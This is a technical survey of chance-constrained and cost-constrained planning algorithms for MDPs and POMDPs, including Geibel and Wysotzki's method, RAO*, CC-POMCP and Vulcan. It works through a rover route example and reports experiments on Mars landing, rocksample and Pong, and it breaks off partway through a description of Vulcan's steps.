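Charnes and Cooper's *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) introduced chance constraints to mathematical optimisation. A chance constraint contains random quantities and must hold with at least a stated probability. In a problem with many steps, this probability can apply to each step or to the whole run. If each of 50 independent steps has a 1% risk of failure, the run fails almost 40% of the time. A joint chance constraint limits the risk for the whole run, which is the risk that spacecraft operators care about.

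In the 1970s, water management researchers combined chance constraints with dynamic programming to plan releases from reservoirs. Rossman's *Reliability-constrained dynamic programing and randomized release rules in reservoir management* (1977) handled the constraint with a multiplier. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, credit Rossman with the chance-constrained MDP. But Ono and colleagues point out that Rossman limited the expected number of failures, which can be much larger than the probability of failure. Suppose a reservoir runs dry in only 2% of decades, but stays dry for five years each time. Its expected number of dry years per decade is 0.1, five times the probability that it runs dry in a given decade.

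### Ending the run at failure

A constrained MDP limits the expected sum of costs incurred at each step. The probability of ever failing is not generally such a sum, but it becomes one if failure ends the run. *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (Geibel, 2001) posed the problem this way, and Geibel and Wysotzki later gave a short proof that the probability of failure equals the expected sum.

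They add one extra state in which nothing more happens. A run that reaches a failure state moves from there to the extra state at a cost of 1. A run that ends without failing moves there at no cost, and every other step is free. Each run therefore costs 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, so

V_C(π) = 1 × P(failure) + 0 × P(no failure) = P(failure).

The process incurs the cost when it leaves a failure state, so that the formula also holds for a run that starts in one. With this construction, the linear program and the multiplier from the previous section apply unchanged to chance constraints.

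The equality requires an undiscounted cost. If the reward has a discount factor below 1 and the cost does not, the weighted sum of the two is no longer the value of an ordinary MDP. Geibel and Wysotzki found that their learning algorithm could then oscillate between policies. They suggest discounting both during learning, which understates the risk, and checking the undiscounted risk against the limit. The discounted risk is the probability of failure if the mission has a chance of 1−γ of ending harmlessly at every step.

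If the run continues after a failure, as it does for the reservoir, the total cost counts failures. Counting only the first failure restores the equality, but the planner then has to track whether it has already failed, which can double the number of states. It also has no further reason to avoid failure once it has failed. Geibel and Wysotzki relied on this in an experiment with a storage tank, where the controller loses reward when the outflow departs from an ideal rate. They gave every failed run a future value of zero, the best possible, reasoning that the controller could then hold the ideal outflow because further violations of the tank's limits would not affect the chance constraint. Ayton and Williams assume that failure ends the mission, which they say avoids having to discuss how a planner should act afterwards. This assumption is reasonable for a wrecked vehicle, but less so for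 a reservoir, which can stay in use after running dry.

### Fixed penalties for failure

A simpler way to discourage failure is to subtract a fixed penalty p from the reward whenever a run fails, and then solve an ordinary MDP. Geibel and Wysotzki object that the user won't know how large the risk will be. Also, no value of p makes the coast the rover's best choice, and the same is true of the multiplier λ.

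| Penalty p | Safe: 4 | Coast: 6 − 0.04p | Gap: 10 − 0.10p | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 4.4 | 6 | Gap |
| 55 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.5 | Gap |
| 65 | 4 | 3.4 | 3.5 | Safe |
| 80 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 | Safe |

The gap is the best route if the penalty is below 60, and the safe route is best if the penalty is above 60. The risk therefore drops from 0.10, twice the limit, straight to zero. If the coast earned 6.5 instead of 6, it would be the best route for penalties between 58.3 and 62.5, but a user who did not already know the risks could easily miss that range.

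Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm adjusts the penalty automatically. It learns from simulated or real runs, and maximises

ξ × (expected reward) − (probability of failure),

which amounts to a penalty of 1/ξ for failure when reward and risk have the same discount factor. It starts with ξ = 0, where only the risk counts, and so first finds out whether any policy can satisfy the limit. It then raises ξ in small steps until the risk exceeds the limit. For the rover, this happens at ξ = 1/60, when the gap replaces the safe route. The algorithm would therefore keep the safe route, with its reward of 4, and never find the coast.

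In less awkward problems, the algorithm finds intermediate policies. One test used a 6-by-6 grid with failure squares along two sides and two goals, one of them next to the failure squares. Each move had a 21% chance of going in a wrong direction, and the risk could not exceed 0.13 from any starting square. The policy with the lowest risk had an average value of 0.442. The policy with the highest value reached 0.460 but exceeded the risk limit from two squares. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two that stayed within the limit from every square.

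For 16 steps, the controller had to keep the outflow from a storage tank to a distillation column near 0.8 while random inflows pushed the tank's level towards its upper and lower limits. Geibel and Wysotzki compared their learned controller with a plan that Li and colleagues had computed in 2002 by nonlinear programming. When the level had to stay within its limits with probability 0.9, the learned controller's squared deviation from the ideal outflow was 0.020, against 0.048 for the earlier plan. Much of this advantage came from feedback, because the learned controller could react to the current level, while the earlier plan fixed all 16 outflows in advance. When Geibel and Wysotzki made their own method fix the outflows in advance too, its deviation rose to 0.062.

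They also tried an algorithm that defines risk as variability of the reward, as was common at the time. At every risk setting, it kept the outflow at 0.8, which earns the best possible reward with no variation, even when the tank overflows.

Undurti and How (2010), in *An online algorithm for constrained POMDPs*, studied planning for a team of human and robot first responders in a city. They showed that replacing constraints with large penalties does not give good solutions, even in a relatively simple problem. Their method keeps the limit on cost separate from the reward and plans online, one decision at a time. Before the mission, it computes a cautious policy that minimises cost. During the mission, it searches a fixed number of steps ahead, uses the cautious policy to estimate the cost beyond that depth, and discards branches that would exceed the limit.

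The estimate is needed because a danger can lie just beyond the search depth. Without it, a robot could enter a street that looks safe for the next three steps but has only dangerous exits. On Undurti and How's example problem, the policies were comparable to those of an algorithm that does all its planning in advance. Ayton and Williams caution that such methods need additional planning to ensure that a safe continuation exists, and that this planning may have to search a large state space.

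### Adding up the risks of each step

Ono and colleagues reduced a joint chance constraint to a cost limit without ending the run at failure. Their method uses the union bound, also called Boole's inequality, according to which the probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities:

P(s₁ ∈ F or … or s_N ∈ F) ≤ P(s₁ ∈ F) + … + P(s_N ∈ F).

The right-hand side is the expected number of steps spent in failure states, which is an ordinary expected cost. A policy that keeps this sum within d also keeps the probability of failure within d.

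The method is conservative because the sum counts a run once for each step at which it fails, so it may rule out policies that satisfy the original limit. With two independent steps that each have a risk of 0.05, the sum is 0.10 and the true probability of failure is 0.0975. With risks of 0.005, they are 0.01 and 0.009975, so the overstatement shrinks with the square of the risk. It can be much larger when failures cluster, because a simulated vehicle that stays inside an obstacle for ten steps counts as ten failures. If failure ends the run, each run counts at most once and the bound is exact.

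To solve the resulting problem, Ono and colleagues apply a penalty of λ for each step in a failure state and search for the right λ, as described in the previous section. There may be no λ whose best policy meets the limit exactly, so the search narrows λ down to a small interval and returns the policy from the upper end, which stays within the limit. The expected reward of this policy is below the optimum by at most λ times the unused part of the limit. For the rover, the search would settle just above λ = 60 and return the safe route. This leaves the whole 0.05 unused, so the bound on the loss is 60 × 0.05 = 3, which equals the difference between the safe route's reward of 4 and the coin toss's 7.

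In their first experiments, Ono and colleagues planned paths for a vehicle on a 100-by-100 grid with obstacles and random disturbances. On one map, the vehicle took a narrow gap between obstacles when the limit on the probability of failure was 10%, a wider gap when it was 1% or 0.1%, and a longer detour when it was 0.01%. On another map, they compared the limit with the sum of the risks at each step and with the share of failures in 10,000 simulated runs.

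| Limit | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of step risks | 8.70% | 0.95% | 0.09% |
| Simulated failures | 8.05% | 0.81% | 0.06% |

The search for λ leaves part of each limit unused. Most of the difference between the summed risks and the simulated failures comes from the union bound, which is only slightly conservative here. The evidence is weaker for the 0.1% limit, where the simulation produced about six failures and the sum predicts nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

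The Mars landing experiment used real terrain, a square two kilometres on each side at the East Margaritifer site. A lander corrects its course three times, by up to 3,000, 20 and 6 metres, and each correction has a random error. The lander must avoid rocks and steep slopes, and it should land where a rover can visit nine science targets with as little driving as possible.

| Limit | Risk of the plan | Expected drive |
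|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.81 m |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.82 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.54 m |

Making the limit a hundred times stricter added less than eight metres to the drive. With a limit of 0.1%, the plan used only about a sixth of the permitted risk. The best landing point had jumped from one science target to another with fewer obstacles around it, and no λ produced a plan in between. The rover's choice jumps from the gap to the safe route in the same way, but the bound limits the lander's possible loss to only 0.67 metres. When the science targets were placed at random, computing a plan took about three minutes on average.

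A third experiment concerned a Moon landing with a risk limit of 10%. Longer transfer orbits let the spacecraft come down more steeply, which shrinks the area where it might land. Allowing 100 days for the journey instead of 10 shortened the expected drive from 676.5 to 648.5 metres. Ono and colleagues also checked 100 simplified Mars landings against an exhaustive search. The loss never exceeded the theoretical bound, and in 24 cases the plan was exactly optimal.

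### Execution risk and RAO*

The method of Ono and colleagues assumes that the planner can see the state, and it computes a value for every state in every round. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO**, addressed chance constraints in POMDPs, where the planner may not even know whether it has already failed. They define the execution risk of a policy as the probability that it violates the safety constraints from the current belief onwards. For a belief b it satisfies the recursion

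er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) Σₒ P(o) er(bₒ).

Here r(b) is the probability that the present state is a failure state. P(o) is the probability that the policy's next action leads to observation o, given that the present state is not a failure state, and bₒ is the resulting belief under the same condition. At the last step, er(b) equals r(b). The factor 1 − r(b) removes the double counting in the union bound. Two independent steps, each with a risk of 0.05, give 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, the exact probability of failure. The chance constraint requires er(b₀) ≤ d for the starting belief b₀.

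The earlier variant of the rover's problem, with a camera and possible loose ground in the gap, shows how execution risk works. The camera reports "firm" with probability 0.76, and the risk of crossing the gap is then 0.026. It reports "loose" with probability 0.24, and the risk is then one third. Suppose the rover takes the gap after "firm" and the coast after "loose", and that the camera's report has no bearing on the coast. The execution risk at the start is

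0.76 × 0.026 + 0.24 × 0.04 ≈ 0.03,

which is within the limit of 0.05. If a lost rover earns nothing, the expected reward is about 9.7, compared with 7 for the coin toss between the safe route and the gap. This is the best deterministic policy, and it uses the coast, which no fixed penalty selected in the version without a camera.

RAO* finds such policies by a forward search from the starting belief. For each belief that it has not yet explored, it needs an estimate of the reward that is never too low and an estimate of the execution risk that is never too high. The search then repeats these steps:

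1. It follows the policy that currently looks best to a belief at the edge of the explored part.
2. It expands that belief by working out, for each action, the possible observations and the beliefs they lead to, and gives each new belief its two estimates.
3. It discards actions whose risk is already too high, even by the low estimate.
4. It works back to the start, updates the reward and the risk of each belief on the way, and again selects the best action that seems to respect the limit.

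The search ends when the policy that looks best has no unexplored beliefs left. At that point its risk is known exactly. Because the estimates never make another policy look worse than it is, no deterministic policy within the risk limit has a higher expected reward.

For the third step, the planner needs to know how much risk each branch may take. Suppose the limit at belief b is d and h(bⱼ) is the low estimate of the risk after observation oⱼ. Rearranging the recursion shows that the risk after observation oᵢ can be at most

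[ (d − r(b)) / (1 − r(b)) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ P(oⱼ) h(bⱼ) ] / P(oᵢ).

At the rover's start, r(b) is zero. If the planner has no information about the branches and sets every h to zero, the highest risk allowed after the report "loose" is 0.05/0.24 = 0.21. Crossing the gap after that report has a risk of 0.33, so the planner can discard that action without evaluating the other branch.

An action can pass this test and still put the policy over the limit. Suppose another route had a risk of 0.15 after "loose". It would pass, because 0.15 is less than 0.21. But if the rover takes the gap after "firm", that branch uses up 0.02 of the limit, and the highest acceptable risk after "loose" falls to 0.03/0.24 = 0.125. The planner therefore still has to check the whole policy's risk. The 0.125 is higher than the operators' 0.05 because their limit applies before the camera has reported. As in the reply to Haviv's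 objection, the risk still allowed depends on what has happened so far.

Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO* on restoring power supply after faults and on planning for autonomous science agents. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) notes that their work covers only deterministic policies. For the rover without a camera, RAO* would therefore return the coast, which earns 6, and miss the coin toss, which earns 7. Its risk estimates for unexplored beliefs are also low by design, so a policy taken from an unfinished search may break the limit. Ayton and Williams add that good estimates can be hard to develop for a poorly known environment. In the worst case, RAO* recomputes its best policy every time it adds new states and goes through every possible policy. Ayton and Williams's planner, Vulcan, uses Monte Carlo tree search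 instead and does not need such estimates.

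## Putting a price on cost during the search, 2018 to 2024

RAO* works out every possible observation and its probability, so it needs a full model of the problem. A planner that has only a simulator can estimate cost the same way it estimates reward, by averaging simulated runs, but the rule that UCT and POMCP use to select actions has no term for cost. In 2018, Lee and colleagues knew of no tree search that used such averages to keep expected cost within a limit, even for fully observable problems.

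### Pruning by estimated cost

Lee and colleagues point out that the obvious fix, cutting any action whose average cost exceeds the limit d, can make the search throw away a good policy. The average, Q_C(h,a), is taken over the total costs of the simulations that took action a after history h. It is noisy, so a few unlucky simulations can push it above d.

The rover's coast has a true risk of 0.04, just inside the limit of 0.05. There is a 54% chance of at least one crash in the first 19 simulated crossings, and a single crash that early pushes the average risk above 0.05. Once the search rules out the coast, it simulates no more crossings there, so the average stays above the limit.

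Even with perfect estimates, this approach would cut the gap from the search because its risk is 0.10. The search could then no longer find the policy that tosses a coin between the safe route and the gap, which earns 7. The best it could do is the coast, which earns 6.

### One cycle of CC-POMCP

Lee and colleagues' algorithm, CC-POMCP (cost-constrained POMCP), keeps every action in the tree and penalizes cost instead. The penalty is weighted by a multiplier λ, which the algorithm adjusts after every simulation.

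1. The algorithm draws a state from the particles that represent its belief and descends the tree. At each node it takes the action with the highest value of Q_R(h,a) − λQ_C(h,a) + κ√( ln N(h) / N(h,a) ), where Q_R is the average total reward and κ sets the weight of exploration.
2. When it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node and runs a rollout, which estimates the reward and the cost of the remaining steps.
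3. On the way back to the root, it moves both Q_R and Q_C towards the new totals at every node on the path. It also updates c̄(h,a), the average immediate cost of each action.
4. At the root h₀, it finds the action a with the highest Q_R − λQ_C, this time without the exploration bonus, and sets λ ← λ + αₙ( Q_C(h₀,a) − d ).

The step size αₙ shrinks as the number of cycles n grows. If the best-looking action costs more than the limit, λ rises and cost weighs more in the next simulation. If it costs less, λ falls. Each kind of cost has its own multiplier.

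*Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained MDPs*, a companion paper, gives a version called CCUCT for fully observed problems. Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023) apply CC-POMCP to such problems in *C-MCTS* and call it CC-MCP.

Suppose the rover's planner already has accurate averages for all three routes, starts with λ = 20 and uses αₙ = 1000/n. The first six cycles are:

| Cycle | λ | Safe: 4 | Coast: 6 − 0.04λ | Gap: 10 − 0.10λ | Best route | Change in λ |
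|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 4 | 5.2 | 8.0 | Gap | +50.0 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | Safe | −25.0 |
| 3 | 45.0 | 4 | 4.2 | 5.5 | Gap | +16.7 |
| 4 | 61.7 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.8 | Safe | −12.5 |
| 5 | 49.2 | 4 | 4.0 | 5.1 | Gap | +10.0 |
| 6 | 59.2 | 4 | 3.6 | 4.1 | Gap | +8.3 |

In the first cycle the gap looks best. Its cost exceeds the limit by 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, so a step size of 1000 raises λ by 1000 × 0.05 = 50. As the steps shrink, λ swings less and settles at 60, the optimal multiplier from the dual problem.

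Early in a real search, the cost estimates are rough averages. The first five simulated crossings of the gap all succeed 59% of the time. When they do, the gap's estimated cost is zero and λ falls, even though the true risk is twice the limit. Only later crashes will raise λ again.

### Why the updates work

The slope of the dual function g is d − V_C(π), where π is the best policy at the current λ. A corner of g has no single slope, but the same quantity still shows which way to move λ. At any other price μ, the best policy does at least as well as π, so

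g(μ) ≥ V_R(π) − μV_C(π) + μd = g(λ) + (μ − λ)(d − V_C(π)).

If the cost of π exceeds the limit d, the last term is positive for every μ below λ, so the minimum of g must lie at λ or higher. If the cost is below d, the minimum lies at λ or lower. If the cost equals d, λ is already optimal.

The quantity d − V_C(π) is called a subgradient. Moving λ against the subgradient leads to the minimum if the step sizes sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum, as with αₙ = 1/n. Lee and colleagues prove this for a procedure that solves the whole problem again after each change of λ. To avoid that work, CC-POMCP runs one simulation per change and uses its current estimate of the cost.

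It also keeps λ below an upper bound. Suppose some policy π₀ costs at least τ less than the limit. Because the duality gap is zero, g at the optimal multiplier λ∗ equals V∗, the best reward of any feasible policy. Hence V∗ ≥ V_R(π₀) + λ∗τ, and

λ∗ ≤ ( V∗ − V_R(π₀) ) / τ ≤ (Rmax − Rmin) / ( τ(1−γ) ),

where Rmax and Rmin are the largest and smallest rewards for one step. The safe route costs 0.05 less than the rover's limit and earns 4, while V∗ is 7, so the first bound is 3/0.05 = 60, the exact answer. A planner that does not know V∗ has to use the range of rewards instead. For a single step with expected rewards between 4 and 10, this gives 6/0.05 = 120. If the limit is zero and costs cannot be negative, no policy stays below the limit, and the formula gives no bound at all.

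Lee and colleagues have a weaker theorem for the tree search itself. As the number of simulations t grows, either the update moves λ in the right direction, or the cost of the best policy at the current λ is already within M(log t)/t of the limit, for some constant M. The theorem assumes that the planner discards the tree after each change of λ and runs more and more simulations before the next one. But CC-POMCP as they describe it keeps the tree, so its averages mix simulations run with different values of λ.

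The theorem also assumes that the error in the estimated cost shrinks at the rate M(log t)/t. This rate comes from the 2006 analysis of UCT, whose proof Shah and colleagues found to be incomplete. That analysis also concerns the quantity UCT maximises, which here is reward minus λ times cost. When policies tie on that quantity, as the safe route and the gap do at λ = 60, an accurate estimate of it gives little information about cost.

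A reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper objected that penalizing cost is equivalent to limiting it only if the planner finds the optimal policy, which a search with a few seconds per decision may not do. The reviewer gave the example of a search-and-rescue drone that must not run out of battery, for which a planner without a guarantee would be useless. Some of this objection applies to every limit on expected cost, because individual runs can still exceed the limit. But if the search stops early, the average cost can exceed it too.

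### Mixing tied actions

Even with λ at exactly 60, the planner still has to turn the tie between the safe route and the gap into a coin toss. CC-POMCP treats an action aᵢ as tied with the best action a∗ if their values of Q_R − λQ_C differ by at most

ν [ √( ln N(h,aᵢ) / N(h,aᵢ) ) + √( ln N(h,a∗) / N(h,a∗) ) ],

where ν is a constant chosen by the user. The allowance is wide while the planner has few samples and narrows as it collects more. A small linear program then finds probabilities for the tied actions that bring their average cost as close as possible to d. The program penalises a cost below the limit as well as one above it, because a positive λ means that the optimal policy uses the whole limit.

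When there is one kind of cost and two tied actions have costs c₁ and c₂, with c₁ < d < c₂, the action with cost c₂ gets probability (d − c₁)/(c₂ − c₁). For the rover, this is 0.05/0.10, or one half.

The linear program considers only cost, so if the allowance for ties is too wide, it can choose a mix of routes that earns less. At λ = 60, the coast has a value of 3.6, which is 0.4 below the other two routes. With ν = 1 and 100 simulated crossings of each route, the allowance is 0.43, so the coast counts as tied. Taking the coast five times in six and the gap once in six then satisfies the program as well as the coin toss does, but earns 6.67 instead of 7. After 1,000 crossings of each route, the allowance falls to 0.17 and the coast no longer counts as tied.

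An optimal policy needs to randomise in no more states than there are cost limits, so Lee and colleagues expect the planner to need this program in only a very small part of a large problem.

### The budget after each action

After acting, the planner searches again from the new history and needs a new limit. Lee and colleagues adapted a rule that Piunovskiy and Mao had proposed for dynamic programming in 2000. If the policy π at the root picked action a, the remaining budget is

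d′ = [ d − π(a|h) c̄(h,a) − Σₐ′≠ₐ π(a′|h) Q_C(h,a′) ] / ( γ π(a|h) ).

The numerator subtracts the immediate cost of a and the total expected cost of the actions that could have been drawn instead, each weighted by its probability. Dividing by π(a|h) assigns the remainder to the runs that took a, and dividing by γ accounts for the discount on the next step.

Suppose γ = 1 and the rover chooses a route by coin toss, at no cost, then crosses on the next step. If the result is the gap, the remaining budget is 0.05/0.5 = 0.10, just enough for the crossing. If it is the safe route, the remaining budget is (0.05 − 0.5 × 0.10)/0.5 = 0. The rule divides the budget between actions but not between the possible outcomes of one action. Kurečka and colleagues showed that this flaw can lead to a policy that breaks the limit.

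### A toy problem, Rocksample and Pong

Lee and colleagues compared CC-POMCP with a planner that discards actions whose estimated cost is too high and picks one at random if that rules them all out. They first used a small problem where every deterministic policy either exceeds the cost limit of 0.95 or earns less reward than the best randomised policy. CC-POMCP converged to the optimal randomised policy, and the pruning planner to the best deterministic one.

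The second test added costs to *rocksample*, the Mars rover benchmark from Silver and Veness's experiments. Checking a rock with the sensor costs 1, and so does any action with a negative reward. The expected discounted cost must not exceed 1. Lee and colleagues also ran CALP, a solver that uses approximate linear programming and needs a full model. CALP had ten minutes to compute a policy in advance. The table gives the average cost of each planner.

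| Grid, rocks | States | CC-POMCP | CALP | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 7 | 3,201 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 12.74 |
| 7 × 7, 8 | 12,544 | 0.56 | 1.20 | 13.92 |
| 11 × 11, 11 | 247,808 | 0.09 | no result | 15.29 |
| 15 × 15, 15 | 7,372,800 | 0.69 | no result | 16.27 |

On the smallest grid, CC-POMCP earned a reward of 11.36 with more than two seconds of search per move, close to CALP's 12.77. On the next grid, CALP's policy exceeded the limit, while CC-POMCP stayed within it and earned a higher average reward of 9.36. The pruning planner behaved almost randomly on every grid, because early simulations made all its actions look too costly.

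The largest grid tests scale more than difficulty. Another reviewer observed that the rocks are independent of one another, so *rocksample* amounts to many small, easy problems joined by a route-planning problem. The reviewer would have preferred a problem like oil exploration, where a test well also gives information about other sites and there are separate budgets for wells, distance and energy.

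CC-POMCP's cost of 0.09 on the 11-by-11 grid was less than a tenth of the limit. In later tests, Parthasarathy and colleagues and Kurečka and colleagues also found the method over-cautious, which Kurečka's group attributed partly to the slow convergence of λ. Parthasarathy's group measured average rewards of 13.72, 9.83 and 5.26 for CC-POMCP on the three smaller grids, with about a million simulations, in a version of *rocksample* where only the sensor has a cost.

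In the third test, CC-POMCP played the Atari game Pong against the built-in opponent. The planner receives the game's 1,024 bits of memory, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible states. A player scores a point when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 points wins. Lee and colleagues gave the paddle a cost of 0 per step in the centre of the screen, 1 in the areas beside it and 2 near the edges, as if a human adviser had told it to stay in the middle. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 200, so a limit of 200 has no effect.

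| Limit | CC-POMCP: cost | CC-POMCP: score | Pruning: cost | Pruning: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 133.00 | 21.0–0.0 | 136.66 | 21.0–0.0 |
| 100 | 99.88 | 20.7–1.4 | 110.88 | 3.9–18.9 |
| 50 | 49.95 | 20.7–2.8 | 130.40 | 0.6–21.0 |
| 30 | 30.40 | 13.2–13.2 | 131.37 | 0.5–21.0 |
| 20 | 25.36 | 2.2–20.1 | 131.37 | 0.5–21.0 |

CC-POMCP could give up more than half of its unrestricted movement and still win easily. At a limit of 30 it was even with the opponent, and at 20 it lost nearly every point. The average cost stayed close to the limit down to 30, where it was over by 0.40, within the reported margin of 0.46. At 20 it was 27% over the limit, so the reviewer's worry about searches with limited time was justified here. Pong has no hidden state, and one reviewer called it a very contrived test, but the multiplier did produce very different compromises in the same game when only the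 cost limit changed.

### Continuous actions and observations

Several later planners reuse the multiplier update. Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer (2022) extended it in *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* to problems where actions and observations can take any value in a range, such as a steering angle or a distance reading. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) applies it to a limit on the average of the worst outcomes.

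CC-POMCP fails on such problems because a simulated distance reading almost never occurs twice. Each simulation creates a new node below the root that is not visited again, so the tree never grows more than one step deep. The usual remedy, progressive widening, lets a node with N visits gain another child only while it has at most kN^α children. With k = 1 and α = 1/2, a node has about 10 children after 100 visits and about 100 after 10,000. The other simulations revisit existing children, so the tree grows deeper.

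Widening alone causes a problem when the state is hidden. If every observation is unique, each observation node contains only the one simulated state that produced it, and the search below that node plans as if the state were known. Two existing planners avoid this. POMCPOW gradually builds up a set of particles at each observation node, and PFT-DPW searches over beliefs, each represented by a set of particles. Jamgochian and colleagues added the multiplier update to both. The constrained version of POMCPOW is called CPOMCPOW.

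Jamgochian and colleagues also noticed that the planners became too cautious when they averaged simulated costs up the tree. For example, a junction might have one harmless exit and one fatal exit. If exploration sends a tenth of the simulations through the fatal exit, the average cost of reaching the junction is 0.10, although a planner that arrived there could take the harmless exit. With a limit of 0.05, the search would avoid the junction unnecessarily. They therefore pass the lowest cost available at a node up the tree. This removes the effect of exploration, but it can understate the cost if the planner later takes a higher-cost action to gain reward.

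### A separate multiplier at every node

CC-POMCP sets λ by the cost at the root and uses it throughout the tree. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes the search shortsighted. In its example, total cost must not exceed 1, and the best plan takes a somewhat risky first action followed by a careful second one. No single λ produces this plan, because a high λ leads the search to a cautious belief with little reward, and a low λ leads it to a high-reward belief that breaks the limit.

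Like the rover's coast, the careful plan is not the best choice under any λ. Whenever this is true of a plan, some random mixture of other plans earns more reward at the same cost or less, so the careful plan is optimal only for a planner that does not randomise. A search with the correct λ and the right mixture would do better, but in practice it may have neither by the time it has to act. Local multipliers could help it use its simulations on more useful parts of the tree.

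Stocco and colleagues give every history h its own multiplier λ(h), which starts at the value of its parent. Each simulation carries a remaining budget down the tree. After action a, the budget changes from d(h) to

d(hao) = ( d(h) − c̄(h,a) ) / γ,

whatever the observation o. On the way back up, each node on the path adjusts its own multiplier,

λ(h) ← max{ 0, λ(h) + α( Q_C(h,a) − d(h) ) },

with a step size α that depends on the number of visits to that node. The planner can therefore charge little for cost in a branch with plenty of budget left and much more in a branch that is close to its limit. A plus sign after an algorithm's name marks this change.

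In the LightDark test, an agent that does not know its exact position must move towards a light to locate itself, then reach a goal without entering a costly region beyond the light. The largest safe first step is 5. With 600,000 search queries, CPOMCPOW+ spent 63% of its root visits on this step and chose it in 82% of runs, while CPOMCPOW spent 49% of its root visits on it and chose it in 65% of runs.

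In the Tiger problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen for it or open a door. With a single multiplier, λ settled at a low value and the agent often opened a door at once. With local multipliers, λ stayed higher at the root than after listening, so the search explored listen-first plans more thoroughly. The third problem, Spillpoint, involves injecting carbon dioxide into underground rock without causing a leak. Stocco and colleagues ran Tiger and LightDark 100 times each and Spillpoint ten times.

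| Problem and limit | Multipliers | Reward | Average cost | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 0.9 | Single | −4.83 | 0.66 | 59% |
| Tiger, 0.9 | Local | −16.17 | 0.30 | 27% |
| LightDark, 0.1 | Single | 30.31 | 0.092 | 10% |
| LightDark, 0.1 | Local | 28.00 | 0.017 | 2% |
| Spillpoint, 0 | Single | 3.90 | 0.001 | 80% |
| Spillpoint, 0 | Local | 3.93 | 0.001 | 90% |

Stocco and colleagues consider the local version a success because fewer runs exceeded the limit on Tiger and LightDark. But the problem they set out to solve limits the average cost, and the single multiplier already met that limit on both. It also earned much more reward on Tiger, so it found the better policy there by the definition of a constrained MDP. On LightDark, the difference in reward is well within the standard errors of about 7.5. The local version suits operators who care how many individual runs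 exceed the limit, although it does not restrict that number directly.

The rule for the remaining budget probably explains some of the extra caution. It gives every observation the same budget, whereas a limit on average cost would let the planner incur more cost after one observation if it incurred less after another. On Spillpoint, where any leak exceeds the limit, a single high multiplier is enough, and local multipliers made little difference.

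Local multipliers can also slow the search, because each one has to converge separately. Nodes deep in the tree get few visits, so their multipliers may stay close to their initial values. The costs and rewards of individual runs still vary widely, and a search that stops early can choose a policy that exceeds the cost limit.

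## Testing risk inside the sampled tree, 2018 to 2024

Some planners check the risk limit on the sampled tree itself instead of steering the search with a multiplier. This is difficult because the risk allowed on one branch depends on what the policy does on the others, which is not settled until the search finishes. Ayton and Williams's planner Vulcan avoids this problem by applying a stricter test to each history separately.

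### Sequence execution risk

Let r(s,a) be the probability that action a in state s leads directly to a failure state. For a history h of n steps that contains only safe states, let

S(h) = (1 − r(s₀,a₀)) × … × (1 − r(sₙ₋₁,aₙ₋₁)),

the product of the probabilities of surviving each step. The sequence execution risk of the history is

ser(h) = (1 − S(h)) / S(h).

A history that ends in failure has a sequence execution risk of zero. For the rover, the value is 0.1/0.9 = 0.111 for a safe crossing of the gap and 0.04/0.96 = 0.042 for a safe crossing of the coast. Nine in ten gap crossings are safe and the tenth fails, so the average value for the gap is 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.10, which is the true risk of crossing it.

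The average equals the failure probability for longer missions too. Let p(h) be the probability that a policy produces the history h. Summing over all safe histories,

Σ p(h) ser(h) = Σ p(h)/S(h) − Σ p(h).

The last sum is the probability that the policy never fails. The sum before it equals 1, because p(h)/S(h) is the probability of h in a modified world where no action can fail and the probabilities of the safe outcomes are scaled up to sum to 1. The right-hand side is therefore 1 − P(no failure), the policy's failure probability.

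If every history that a policy can produce has a sequence execution risk of at most d, the average is also at most d, so the policy satisfies the chance constraint. The planner can check each history separately, without knowing what the policy does elsewhere. With the operators' limit of 0.05, the coast passes this test but the gap fails, so Vulcan chooses the coast, which has a reward of 6.

A policy can fail the test and still satisfy the chance constraint. In the example of the rover with a camera, where the state includes the camera's report, crossing the gap scores 0.027 after the report "firm" and passes, but scores 0.5 after "loose" and fails. The rover therefore takes the coast after "loose", which gives the best deterministic policy. If there were another route with a risk of 0.10 after "loose", combining it with the gap after "firm" would give an overall risk of 0.76 × 0.026 + 0.24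 × 0.10 ≈ 0.044, which is within the limit. Vulcan would still reject that route, because the history scores 0.111 and the test doesn't let one branch use the risk that another leaves unused. The test is also slightly too strict for a single route, since a risk of 0.049 is within the limit but fails with a score of 0.0515.

However, this strictness rules out some policies that are acceptable only on average, such as the coin toss between the safe route and the gap. Under Vulcan's test, the combined risk of the actions in any safe history is at most 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048.

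Vulcan considers only deterministic policies, so it would not find the coin toss anyway. Ayton and Williams prefer such policies because mission planners can interpret and repeat them more easily, and because randomised policies are hard to execute reliably when several agents must work together.

### Sampling, deletion and clean-up

Vulcan plans a whole mission of fixed length in advance. It repeats these steps until time runs out:

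1. It follows the UCT rule from the start to the last step of the mission and adds every state it visits to the tree. Ordinary tree search discards most of each rollout, but Ayton and Williams designed Vulcan for problems where computing a reward is expensive, so it stores everything.
2. It calculates the sequence execution risk of the finished history. If the history passes the test, Vulcan updates the visit counts and average rewards along the path.
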